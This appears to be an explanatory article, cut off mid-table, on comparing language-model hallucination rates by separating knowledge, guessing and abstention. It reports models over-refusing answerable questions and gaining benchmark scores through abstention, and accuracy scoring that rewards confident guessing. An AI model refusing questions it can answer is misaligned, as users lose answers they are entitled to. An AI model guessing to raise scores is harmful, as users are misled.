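# Separating what a model knows from how it handles not knowing when comparing hallucination rates

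## Knowing, guessing and abstaining in factual question tests

A large language model learns many facts while being trained to predict text, and it can later reproduce them without looking anything up. When a user asks about a fact the model didn't learn, it may say that it doesn't know, or it may give a wrong name or date that looks correct. Such an answer is commonly called a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as a plausible but false statement. Developers and testing firms publish hallucination rates for models, and readers compare them. The rates are hard to compare because models differ both in what they know and in how they behave when they don't know.

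### One question, three grades

Most of these rates come from closed-book tests. The tester puts several thousand short questions, each with one agreed answer, to a model that has no search tool. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced a widely used test of this kind, SimpleQA, with 4,326 questions. One of them asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A second language model acts as grader, compares each response with that reference answer and gives it one of three grades:

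- Correct, if the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Wout Weghorst" passes, with or without the minutes of his goals.
- Incorrect, if anything in the response contradicts the reference answer, as "Virgil van Dijk" does.
- Not attempted, if the response neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. "I don't know" falls here, and so does advice to look it up online.

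Hedged wrong answers can be classified in more than one way. SimpleQA marks a response incorrect if it names Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk may have scored too, because a hedged contradiction is still a contradiction. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) instead reserve "hallucination" for confident errors and group "I am not sure but maybe ..." with abstentions, as expressed uncertainty. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, and four reported having done so. Two published hallucination rates can therefore differ because of their definitions alone, even if the models behave the same way. Here, a wrong answer is one that the grader marks incorrect, hedged or not.

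Other tests vary the scheme slightly. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up successor, keeps the three grades but lists recurring types of response that automatic graders grade inconsistently, including some where the inconsistency is over whether the model attempted an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, adds a grade for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. It also instructs the model to answer only if it is confident. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells a model that does not know the answer to be clear about it, adding that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer."

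This section covers only short questions of this sort. Long answers are harder to score because the model also chooses how many claims to make. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer with one true fact and an answer with 50 true facts and no errors both have perfect precision, though the first is far easier to produce. Behaviour on short answers also may not carry over to long ones. In a controlled experiment, *HalluHard* (2026) found substantially more abstention on short questions than in long open-ended writing.

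### What goes into a count of wrong answers

In a hypothetical exam of 100 short-answer questions, students may leave blanks. One student, Ana, knows 60 of the answers, meaning she would get 60 right if she had to answer every question. That share is her knowledge coverage, and an answer she gives because blanks are not allowed is a forced answer. Her knowledge boundary separates the 60 questions she knows from the other 40. The boundary is always specific to a test, since a model that misses a question in one wording sometimes gets it right in another.

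Left to herself, Ana answers 54 of the 60 questions she knows and leaves six blank because she is unsure. Of the 40 she doesn't know, she leaves 30 blank and guesses wrong on the other ten. Three of her classmates each differ from her in one respect.

Ben differs from Ana only in how much he knows; he has studied less and knows 20 answers. Like her, he leaves blank one in ten of the questions he knows and guesses at one in four of those he doesn't. There are 80 he doesn't know, so he guesses wrongly 20 times.

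Carla knows the same 60 answers as Ana and is about as good at judging where her knowledge runs out. They differ in willingness to answer, which is how confident someone must be before answering. Carla writes down more hunches, so she gets four more answers right than Ana, 58 in all, and ten more wrong.

Dev also knows 60 answers and leaves 36 questions blank, as many as Ana. But he skips 16 questions he would have got right and only 20 of the 40 he would have got wrong, so he gives 20 wrong answers. He is weak at discrimination, the ability to separate the questions he would get wrong from those he would get right.

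| Student | Right if forced to answer all | Right | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 54 | 10 | 36 |
| Ben | 20 | 18 | 20 | 62 |
| Carla | 60 | 58 | 20 | 22 |
| Dev | 60 | 44 | 20 | 36 |

A teacher who saw only the wrong answers would think Ben, Carla and Dev had the same problem and were each twice as unreliable as Ana. But they need very different remedies, and Ben's is to study. A penalty for wrong answers might bring Carla's results in line with Ana's within a week, but it would make Dev leave more questions blank, and he would lose right answers as well as wrong ones.

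Willingness to answer is the easiest of these quantities to change in a language model, and scoring rules affect it directly. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. If only right answers count, answering always raises it. In OpenAI's example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, but no chance if it abstains. Prompts also change willingness. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* that a request for caution can raise a model's refusal rate without making it any better at choosing what to refuse.

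Real models can differ greatly in their willingness to answer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini answered almost as many correctly, 22%, but got only 26% wrong because it abstained on 52%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test that checks what models write about an entity against a stored description, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the description 38.80% of the time, yet Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of questions and Gemma on 58.67%. Equal scores imply equal knowledge only if the more cautious model would have got nothing right among the questions it declined. If it would have got some right, it knows more than its score shows, like Ana, who knows 60 answers but shows 54. *KGHaluBench* nevertheless interprets its pair as equal in knowledge and different only in caution.

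To test discrimination, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, had four small open models answer trivia questions, ranked each model's answers by the probability the model had assigned to its own words, and kept only the top half. The share correct rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base version of Llama-3-8B, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2-9B, the most accurate of the four. Gemma gained less partly because it started higher and had less room to rise. But Llama also did better on a measure without that problem, with a right answer carrying more confidence than a wrong one about 85% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemma. Gemma was therefore more accurate than Llama, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Four models of seven to nine billion parameters can't establish a general rule, and the ranking changed when Cacioli corrected a scoring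 fault, although Gemma came last both before and after.

The three quantities can vary separately but are not wholly independent. OpenAI observes that a small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer. Knowing more can make it harder to decide whether to answer, because more of the questions fall near the limit of what the model knows.

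### Two senses of "calibration"

Discussions of hallucination often call a model well or badly calibrated. In the strict sense, calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Of all the answers it gives with 75% confidence, 75% should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps.

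A model can score perfectly on this test and still be no help in finding its errors. Cacioli describes a model that reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence figures don't show which answers are wrong. He compares it with a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. That model's calibration error is 16 percentage points, mostly because the answers marked 60% are never correct. A user would still much prefer the second model, because discarding the answers marked 60% removes every error.

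So good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination, and Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, stress that the reverse fails too. The gap turns up in measurements. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of reading a model's confidence and found calibration errors of 0.036 for confidence the model states in words and 0.043 for a signal based on the consensus of its answers, a difference well within chance. The consensus signal nonetheless had more than double the resolution, meaning that it sorted answers into groups whose accuracy differed far more. (The pooled calibration figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the match is looser than the decimals suggest.)

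Training can also improve calibration alone. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for accurate confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The model had learned to redistribute its reports among a few frequently used confidence values so that its average confidence matched its accuracy.

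Wei and colleagues introduce calibration loosely, as whether models "know what they know", before giving the strict definition with the 75% example. Jackson and colleagues credit Claude 4.1 Opus with "stronger calibration" because it combined high accuracy with few wrong answers. Models don't give confidence figures on this test, so it cannot measure calibration in the strict sense. Jackson and colleagues are describing a combination of discrimination and willingness. By that usage Carla and Dev are both badly calibrated, which hides the fact that a change of instructions would fix Carla's problem but not Dev's.

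### Two senses of "coverage"

"Coverage" causes similar confusion. In selective prediction, the study of machine learning systems that are allowed to abstain, it means the share of questions a system answers. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) defines it as the fraction of the test set on which the model makes a prediction, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes it as (C + E)/N, with C correct answers and E errors on N questions. Work on what models know uses the word differently. In *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), "knowledge coverage" concerns how much of the relevant body of facts a model has available.

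Here knowledge coverage, written *a*, is the share of test questions a model gets right when it must answer every one. Its attempt rate is the share it chooses to answer. Carla's knowledge coverage is 60% and her attempt rate is 78%. Ben's figures are 20% and 38%. Papers on selective prediction use "coverage" to mean the attempt rate, so a reader could mistake Carla's 78% for a measure of her knowledge and overestimate it by 18 percentage points.

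### Who needs the comparison

A company choosing a model mostly needs to know how many wrong answers it will give to the questions staff ask, and the cause of those errors matters little. Even so, the ranking depends on what the company wants. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, calculated among responses that are not correct, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. The firm's composite index now counts accuracy and hallucination rate as separate components, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. For a buyer who plans to attach a search tool, a model's ability to tell what it knows from what it doesn't may matter more than how much it knows. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which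 got only 16% of their questions right but seldom guessed, could suit that job because it can pass the questions it cannot answer to the tool.

Developers need to know why a new version's scores changed to decide what to work on next. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second to Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience accuracy. A higher accuracy score can come from more knowledge or more guessing, and fewer wrong answers can come from more knowledge or from refusals that will annoy users.

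The problem is hardest for researchers testing a training method, because they want to credit the method only with better judgement. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual. One of them, KnowRL, gives the model 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and minus 1 for an error, so answering scores better on average than declining only when the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. The released KnowRL model abstains on most SimpleQA questions. Its score rose from 2.00 to 5.71 in the reproduction, but Amatya and colleagues attribute the rise to the metric's exclusion of refusals. When they trained all five methods on the same starting model, none significantly beat the untrained version on short questions. To show that a method like KnowRL improves judgement, a researcher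 would have to measure discrimination separately, with knowledge held fixed, since extra refusals alone can raise the score.

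## How a difference in knowledge distorts a hallucination comparison

Comparing two models that refuse equally often doesn't control for caution if one knows more than the other. Suppose two models take the same test of 1,000 questions. One knows 300 of the answers and the other knows 700. Each declines 300 questions, all of which it would have got wrong. The less knowledgeable model declines 300 of the 700 questions it can't answer and gets the other 400 wrong. The more knowledgeable model declines all 300 of the questions it can't answer, so it gives no wrong answers.

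Both models abstain on 30% of the test, and neither declines a question it knows, but one has an overall error rate of 40% and the other has a rate of zero. Equal abstention rates therefore don't show whether two models are equally good at judging when to abstain. The less knowledgeable model couldn't have lowered its error rate by declining a different 300 questions, because every refusal already prevented an error.

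This limit applies at any refusal rate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares a system that may abstain with an ideal version that ranks its answers perfectly and drops the wrong ones first. If the ideal version attempts no more questions than it knows, it makes no errors. Past that point every attempt is an error, so accuracy on attempted questions can't exceed knowledge coverage divided by attempt rate. At an attempt rate of 70%, the ceiling is 43% for the model that knows 300 answers and 100% for the one that knows 700, and both models in the example reach their ceilings.

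Matching attempt rates is nonetheless a sensible method when knowledge is the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, describe two imaginary models. One attempts only 5% of a test and is right 99% of the time when it does, while the other attempts 80% and is right 90% of the time. The cautious one has fewer errors overall (0.05% against 8%), but the other might also reach 99% if it kept only its surest 5% of answers. They therefore compare methods at the same attempt rate, and they apply the methods to the same starting model. Their formula for the error rate shows why the starting model matters. If abstaining leaves the answers themselves unchanged, it reduces to

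$$r = \frac{r_0 - (1-c)\,d}{c}$$

where *r* is the error rate among attempted questions, *c* is the attempt rate, *r*₀ is the error rate when the model answers everything, and *d* is the share of refusals that fall on questions it would have got wrong. With one starting model, *r*₀ is the same for every method, and only *d* can make a difference. In the example above, *c* is 70% and *d* is 100% for both models, but *r*₀ is 70% for one and 30% for the other. Their error rates on attempted questions come out at 57% and zero.

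Real models show the same effect. In the 2024 SimpleQA results that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reprints, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined about 1% of questions, but GPT-4o got 60.8% wrong and GPT-4o-mini got 90.5% wrong. Caution can't explain that gap, since both models answered almost every question. A pair that Pan and colleagues tested is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 42% of SimpleQA questions and got about 39% wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite declined 41% and got about 51% wrong. Because each model left about two-fifths of the questions unanswered, the gap could come from what the models know, which questions they declined, or both.

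### Four kinds of question

To separate these causes, a tester needs to know whether the model would get each question right if it had to answer, and whether it did answer when it was free to decline. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, used the same two-by-two division. They defined a gap in a model's knowledge by whether the answer it generates is correct. They also considered defining it by what the training data lacks or what the parameters fail to encode, but decided against both because users see only the generated text.

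The table uses two rates in addition to knowledge coverage, *a*. The over-refusal rate, *h*, is the share of known questions that the model declines. The guess rate, *g*, is the share of unknown questions that it answers.

| | Answers | Declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be right if it had to answer | $a(1-h)$ | $ah$ | $a$ |
| Would be wrong if it had to answer | $(1-a)g$ | $(1-a)(1-g)$ | $1-a$ |

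The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) lists "abstention recall", the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstains, which is 1 − *g* here. It also lists an "over-conservativeness score" for needless refusals, which *h* measures too.

An ordinary test yields three totals, and each comes from the cells of the table:

$$\text{correct} = a(1-h)$$

$$\text{wrong} = (1-a)\,g$$

$$\text{abstained} = ah + (1-a)(1-g)$$

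The number of correct answers is the number of questions the model knows minus the number of those it declines. Ana knew 60 answers but declined to give 6 of them, for a score of 54. The number of wrong answers is the number of questions the model doesn't know multiplied by how often it guesses on them. A model can therefore halve its errors either by learning half of what it was missing or by guessing half as often. Abstentions include both needless refusals and proper ones, and a grader who sees only "I don't know" can't tell them apart.

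The equations assume that if a model would answer a question correctly when forced to, it also answers correctly when it chooses to. In practice, answers vary a little with the prompt. Pan and colleagues compared several prompts, including one that ruled out refusal, and found that for any two prompts, the answers were both right or both wrong on more than 90% of the questions answered under both.

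"Known" also includes lucky guesses, which matter a great deal when there are only two options. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reran true-or-false questions on which models had abstained, this time without the "Unknown" option. The models got between 52.5% and 83.4% right, depending on the model and dataset. If *P* is the share correct and half of all guesses are right, the share the models really knew is 2*P* − 1, or between about 5% and 67%. Luck plays a much smaller part when the model has to produce a name or a date unaided.

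### Models S and L

Two invented models, S (small) and L (large), show how the quantities interact. Both take the same 1,000-question test.

| | Model S | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Known and answered | 270 | 665 |
| Known and declined | 30 | 35 |
| Unknown and answered | 280 | 180 |
| Unknown and declined | 420 | 120 |
| Knowledge coverage (*a*) | 30% | 70% |
| Guess rate (*g*) | 40% | 60% |
| Over-refusal rate (*h*) | 10% | 5% |

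L guesses on 60% of the questions it doesn't know, and S on only 40%. Yet L gives wrong answers to 18% of all the questions and S to 28%, so ranking them by overall error rate would suggest that L hallucinates less. L makes fewer errors because there are only 300 questions it doesn't know, compared with 700 for S. L could guess on 93% of those 300 and still only match S's 280 errors.

Which model is better depends on the questions it will be asked. On this mix, L gives fewer wrong answers than S and far more right ones. S would be the better choice if most of the questions were beyond what either model knows, as long as each model's guess rate stayed the same.

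GPT-4o and o1-mini seem to be a real example of this. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o was wrong slightly less often than o1-mini (60.8% of questions against 63.4%), even though it declined only 1% of questions and o1-mini declined 28.5%. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly, and o1-mini 8.1%. Unless o1-mini knew the answers to nearly all the questions it declined, it guessed less often than GPT-4o when it didn't know.

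A model that knows more can still give more wrong answers. In Jackson and colleagues' results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of questions right and Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16%. Among the responses that were not correct, 81% of GPT-5's were wrong answers, compared with 26% of Haiku's. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and Haiku to about 22%. GPT-5's extra knowledge left it with fewer questions to guess at, but it guessed on so many of them that it still made more errors overall.

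A model can also have a low guess rate without good judgement. Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate "without improving a single decision". If S withheld a random half of its 550 answers, it would lose, on average, 140 of its 280 errors and 135 right answers. It would then make fewer errors than L, and its guess rate would be 20%, but its over-refusal rate would rise from 10% to 55%. So *g* and *h* have to be read together, because a model whose judgement has improved can lower one without raising the other.

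### Why three totals are not enough

A tester who runs S once sees the grader's three percentages but not the four cells. The grader reports 27% correct, 28% wrong and 45% abstained for S, and 66.5%, 18% and 15.5% for L. Because the three percentages always add up to 100%, any two determine the third. The tester therefore has only two independent numbers for each model, which isn't enough to solve for the three unknowns *a*, *g* and *h*.

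The missing piece is a single number, the share of all questions that the model declined but would have got right. Call it *x*, and let *C* and *W* be the shares correct and wrong. Then

$$a = C + x, \qquad h = \frac{x}{C+x}, \qquad g = \frac{W}{1-C-x}$$

For S, *x* is 3%, or 30 questions. But other values of *x* fit the same three totals equally well:

| Declined questions it would have got right | *a* | *g* | *h* |
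|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (Model S) | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| 130 | 40% | 47% | 33% |
| 230 | 50% | 56% | 46% |

The model in the bottom row knows the answers to half the test questions and declines to give nearly half of those answers, yet its scorecard is identical to S's. The totals limit the possible values of each quantity, but the limits are wide here because S declines so many questions.

Pan and colleagues found a difference between two models that could not be seen in their SimpleQA totals. Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode got 4% right and GLM-4.5-Air got 5%, and both declined 71%. Pan and colleagues then made each model answer the questions it had declined, and used the results to estimate how closely its tendency to refuse followed its tendency to be wrong. On their scale, 0 means no relation and higher is better. Qwen scored 0.34 and GLM 0.15, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

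One way to fill in *x* without collecting more data is to assume that it is zero, so that accuracy equals knowledge. Jackson and colleagues come close to this when they report accuracy as a guide to a model's overall "embedded knowledge". The assumption introduces an error of only about three percentage points each for S and L, but the error could be far larger for a very cautious model. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test from the HalluLens benchmark in which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate among attempted answers and refused 56.77% of answerable questions. That figure is not an over-refusal rate in the sense used here, because a question can have an answer that Llama doesn't know. To find *h*, the testers would need to know how many of the refused questions Llama would have got right.

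The other shortcut is to assume that the model would have done as well on the questions it declined as on those it answered. S was right on 49% of the questions it attempted, so this method would credit it with about 221 correct answers on the 450 it declined, when the true number is 30. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat abstentions as missing data and show that this assumption is safe only if the missing answers are a random subset. A model with any judgement declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong, so the assumption is least accurate for the models with the best judgement.

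Combining the totals into a more elaborate score doesn't supply the missing number. The technical report *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centric models, tries to measure what a model knows separately from what it does when it doesn't know. It plots the share of each model's non-correct responses that are abstentions against an F-score meant to represent knowledge. On SimpleQA-style tests, the F-score is usually the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. S would score 35% on that measure. If it discarded half its answers at random, it would score 21%, though it would know just as much. The plot is still more informative than a single hallucination rate, but a model can move along the knowledge axis just by abstaining more often.

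Choe and colleagues define the needed quantity as the score a system would have had if it had not been allowed to abstain. For short factual questions graded right or wrong, this score is knowledge coverage. They prove that it can't be recovered from the observed answers if the system always declines the same inputs, since it might be right on all or none of them. It can be recovered if every input has some chance of getting an answer and the test data is independent of the training data. In their motivating example, a customer deciding whether to pay for an image classifier that never abstains can try only a free version that does. But someone testing a language model can usually ask the declined questions again with abstention ruled out. For S, that means collecting 450 more answers. If 30 are right, *a*, *g* and *h* can all be calculated.

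## Choosing a metric: what each error rate divides by

Model S gave 280 wrong answers on its 1,000 questions, and Model L gave 180. A tester can compute three error rates from those counts, depending on the denominator. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 28% for S and 18% for L. Dividing by the questions each model attempted gives 50.9% and 21.3%. Dividing by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, gives 38.4% and 53.7%, which makes L look worse than S.

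Publishers use the term "hallucination rate" for different error rates. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) and OpenAI use it for wrong answers divided by all questions. Jackson and colleagues use it for wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, as does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health-care agents. Rewriting each formula in terms of knowledge coverage (*a*), guess rate (*g*) and over-refusal rate (*h*) shows how much it depends on what a model knows and how much on when it answers or declines.

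### Out of all questions

$$\text{overall error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}} = (1-a)\,g$$

This is the rate for someone who cares how many wrong answers will come back and not why.

The overall error rate doesn't measure needless refusals, because its formula doesn't contain *h*. A model that declined every question it knew the answer to would have the same rate as one that declined none of them, provided both guessed equally often on the rest, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

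The rate also measures total harm only if errors are about equally harmful. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that making up an acronym's meaning does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit.

### Out of questions attempted

$$\text{attempted-only error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{correct}+\text{wrong}} = \frac{(1-a)\,g}{(1-a)\,g + a(1-h)}$$

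This figure is the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has given it, which is what a user reading the answer needs to know. It is about one in two for S and about one in five for L. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* notes that multiplying it by the attempt rate gives the overall error rate. S attempted 55% of the questions and got 50.9% of those wrong, so it got 28% of all the questions wrong.

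The attempted-only rate depends heavily on knowledge. This is easiest to see from the number of wrong answers per right answer:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{g}{1-h}$$

The fraction (1 − *a*)/*a* depends only on what the model knows, and *g*/(1 − *h*) only on how it behaves. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong answers for each right one, which is 2.33 × 0.44 = 1.04 for S and 0.43 × 0.63 = 0.27 for L. L's behaviour term is worse, but its answers are much more likely to be right because it knows so much more.

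Two models with the same tendencies to guess and decline can have very different error rates. Suppose each guesses wrongly on half the questions it doesn't know and declines a fifth of those it does. One knows 20% of the answers and the other knows 80%. On 100 questions, the less knowledgeable model gives 40 wrong answers and 16 right ones, so 71% of its answers are wrong. The more knowledgeable model gives 10 wrong and 64 right, so 14% of its answers are wrong. A developer who saw the rate fall from 71% to 14% between versions might think the new version was more cautious, when the only change was that it knew more answers.

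A model can also lower its attempted-only error rate by answering very few questions. One right answer and 999 refusals give a rate of zero. An extra answer lowers the rate, on average, only if it is more likely to be right than the answers already given. A model that is right on 90% of its attempts would, on average, raise its error rate by answering a question it had an 80% chance of getting right.

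*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, makes the same observation about "attempted accuracy", which is one minus this rate. It uses plain accuracy as the main metric for its closed-book test and reports attempted accuracy beside it. The two metrics rank OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 differently. The older o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly, more than GPT-5 did, but GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3.

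### Out of responses that are not correct

$$\text{non-correct hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{abstained}} = \frac{(1-a)\,g}{(1-a)+ah}$$

Jackson and colleagues describe this rate as the likelihood that a model gives an incorrect answer when it doesn't know the right one, which is *g*. But the formula equals *g* only when *h* is zero. Otherwise the denominator includes questions the model declined even though it knew the answer, and these lower the rate because they add nothing to the count of wrong answers.

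The effect is modest for the two invented models. S's rate of 38.4% is close to its guess rate of 40%, and L's rate of 53.7% is somewhat below its guess rate of 60%. The rate still ranks the two models correctly by guess rate, which neither of the other two error rates does.

The gap grows with both knowledge and over-refusal. In the table below, every model guesses on half the questions it doesn't know, so a perfect measure of guessing would be 50% for every model.

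| Over-refusal rate (*h*) | Knows 20% | Knows 50% | Knows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 48.8% | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| 20% | 47.6% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 35.7% | 19.2% |

At an over-refusal rate of 20%, the model that knows 80% of the answers appears to guess little more than half as often as the one that knows 20%, because needless refusals enlarge the denominator. Out of 100 questions, the more knowledgeable model needlessly refuses 16, which raises its denominator from 20 unknown questions to 36, while the other needlessly refuses four, which raises its denominator from 80 to 84.

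The formula also makes the rate worse when a model gives a right answer instead of declining. If S correctly answered the 30 known questions that it declined, it would still have 280 wrong answers, but its total of responses that were not correct would fall from 730 to 700. Its rate would rise from 38.4% to 40%, although it had become more useful and no less truthful. Readers should therefore consider accuracy alongside this rate.

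### SimpleQA's F-score

In 2024 Wei and colleagues summarised each SimpleQA result in one number, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions (loosely, recall) and accuracy on attempted ones (loosely, precision). If *c* is the share correct and *r* the share refused, this F-score simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{2-r} = \frac{2a(1-h)}{1 + a(1-h) + (1-a)\,g}$$

S scores 0.35 and L scores 0.72. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a model can't score well by giving only a few safe answers. The score still gives some credit for caution. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model that answers everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts needs only 19% correct overall to match it.

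*SimpleQA Verified*, the 1,000-question successor to the original test, keeps the metric unchanged. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continually trained models, uses the metric on SimpleQA Verified because it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal".

Under the F-score, a model gains on average by guessing rather than abstaining whenever its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than half its current score, *F*. The F-score is twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number attempted. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2*p* to the numerator, so the score rises if 2*p* is greater than *F*. S would therefore gain from any guess with a better than 17% chance of being right, and L from any with a better than 36% chance. Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure, but that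 threshold applies only to a model with a nearly perfect score. The threshold is lowest for weak models, which also have the most questions to guess at.

The F-score also mainly measures knowledge. If S had perfect judgement, answering all 300 questions it knew and no others, it would score 0.46. L scores 0.72 even though it guesses on most of the questions it doesn't know.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) proposes a "Hallucination F1" based on dividing questions into known and unknown. Precision is still the share of answers that are correct, but recall is measured only on questions the model knows, so it equals 1 − *h* in the notation used here. A model with perfect judgement would score 1 however little it knew, but if its judgement is imperfect, precision still depends on coverage. The tester also has to find out which refusals were needless. *Do I Really Know?* notes that assuming there were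 none gives only an upper bound on recall, and that this problem disappears when all the methods being compared start from the same model.

Attempted accuracy and the F-score can move in opposite directions when a model's instructions change but its knowledge doesn't. Pan and colleagues ran five models on SimpleQA with prompts that asked for more or less caution. From each model's least cautious run to its most cautious, attempted accuracy rose by an average of 0.49 on their normalised scale, while the F-score fell by 0.54.

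### Why accuracy favours guessing

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is *a*(1 − *h*). This formula doesn't include the guess rate, so a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal. Kalai and three co-authors argue in a 2025 OpenAI paper that this scoring is a large part of why models still hallucinate after training meant to stop it.

Under such scoring a guess can gain a point but can't lose one, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its rubric might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Since developers choose models and training methods partly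 by these scores, they conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough and that the main benchmarks have to change their scoring.

In the 2026 version of the argument, published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues tested how this would affect a developer's decision whether to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives its original answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows accuracy and net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong).

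| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with | Net score without | Net score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

Subtracting net score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro's share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, while its accuracy fell by ten percentage points. For all four models, a developer would have rejected the safeguard based on accuracy alone but adopted it based on net score.

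The experiment supports the claim about incentives well, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from developers' pursuit of accuracy scores. For that, the paper relies on the general observation that developers optimise what they measure.

The same experiment shows that accuracy can understate knowledge. When the prompt told models to make their best guess and that only correct answers would earn credit, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. The other three models' scores changed by a point at most. In the ordinary run, Claude had apparently declined many questions it could have answered.

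### Net score, penalties and confidence targets

$$\text{net score} = \text{correct} - \text{wrong} = a(1-h) - (1-a)\,g$$

S has a net score of −1 and L has 48.5. Kalai and colleagues take the name "net score" from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The main index of AA-Omniscience uses the same calculation.

Net score takes one point off for each wrong answer, but a tester can choose any penalty. If the penalty is *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, and abstaining earns zero. Answering pays only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make it pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester therefore sets

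$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, so answering with even a 51% chance of being right raises a model's expected net score. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than accuracy's threshold of zero but not suitable for every use. The next table applies the thresholds from their experiment to S and L, assuming that neither model changes its behaviour.

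| Answering pays above | Penalty per wrong answer | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 27 | 66.5 |
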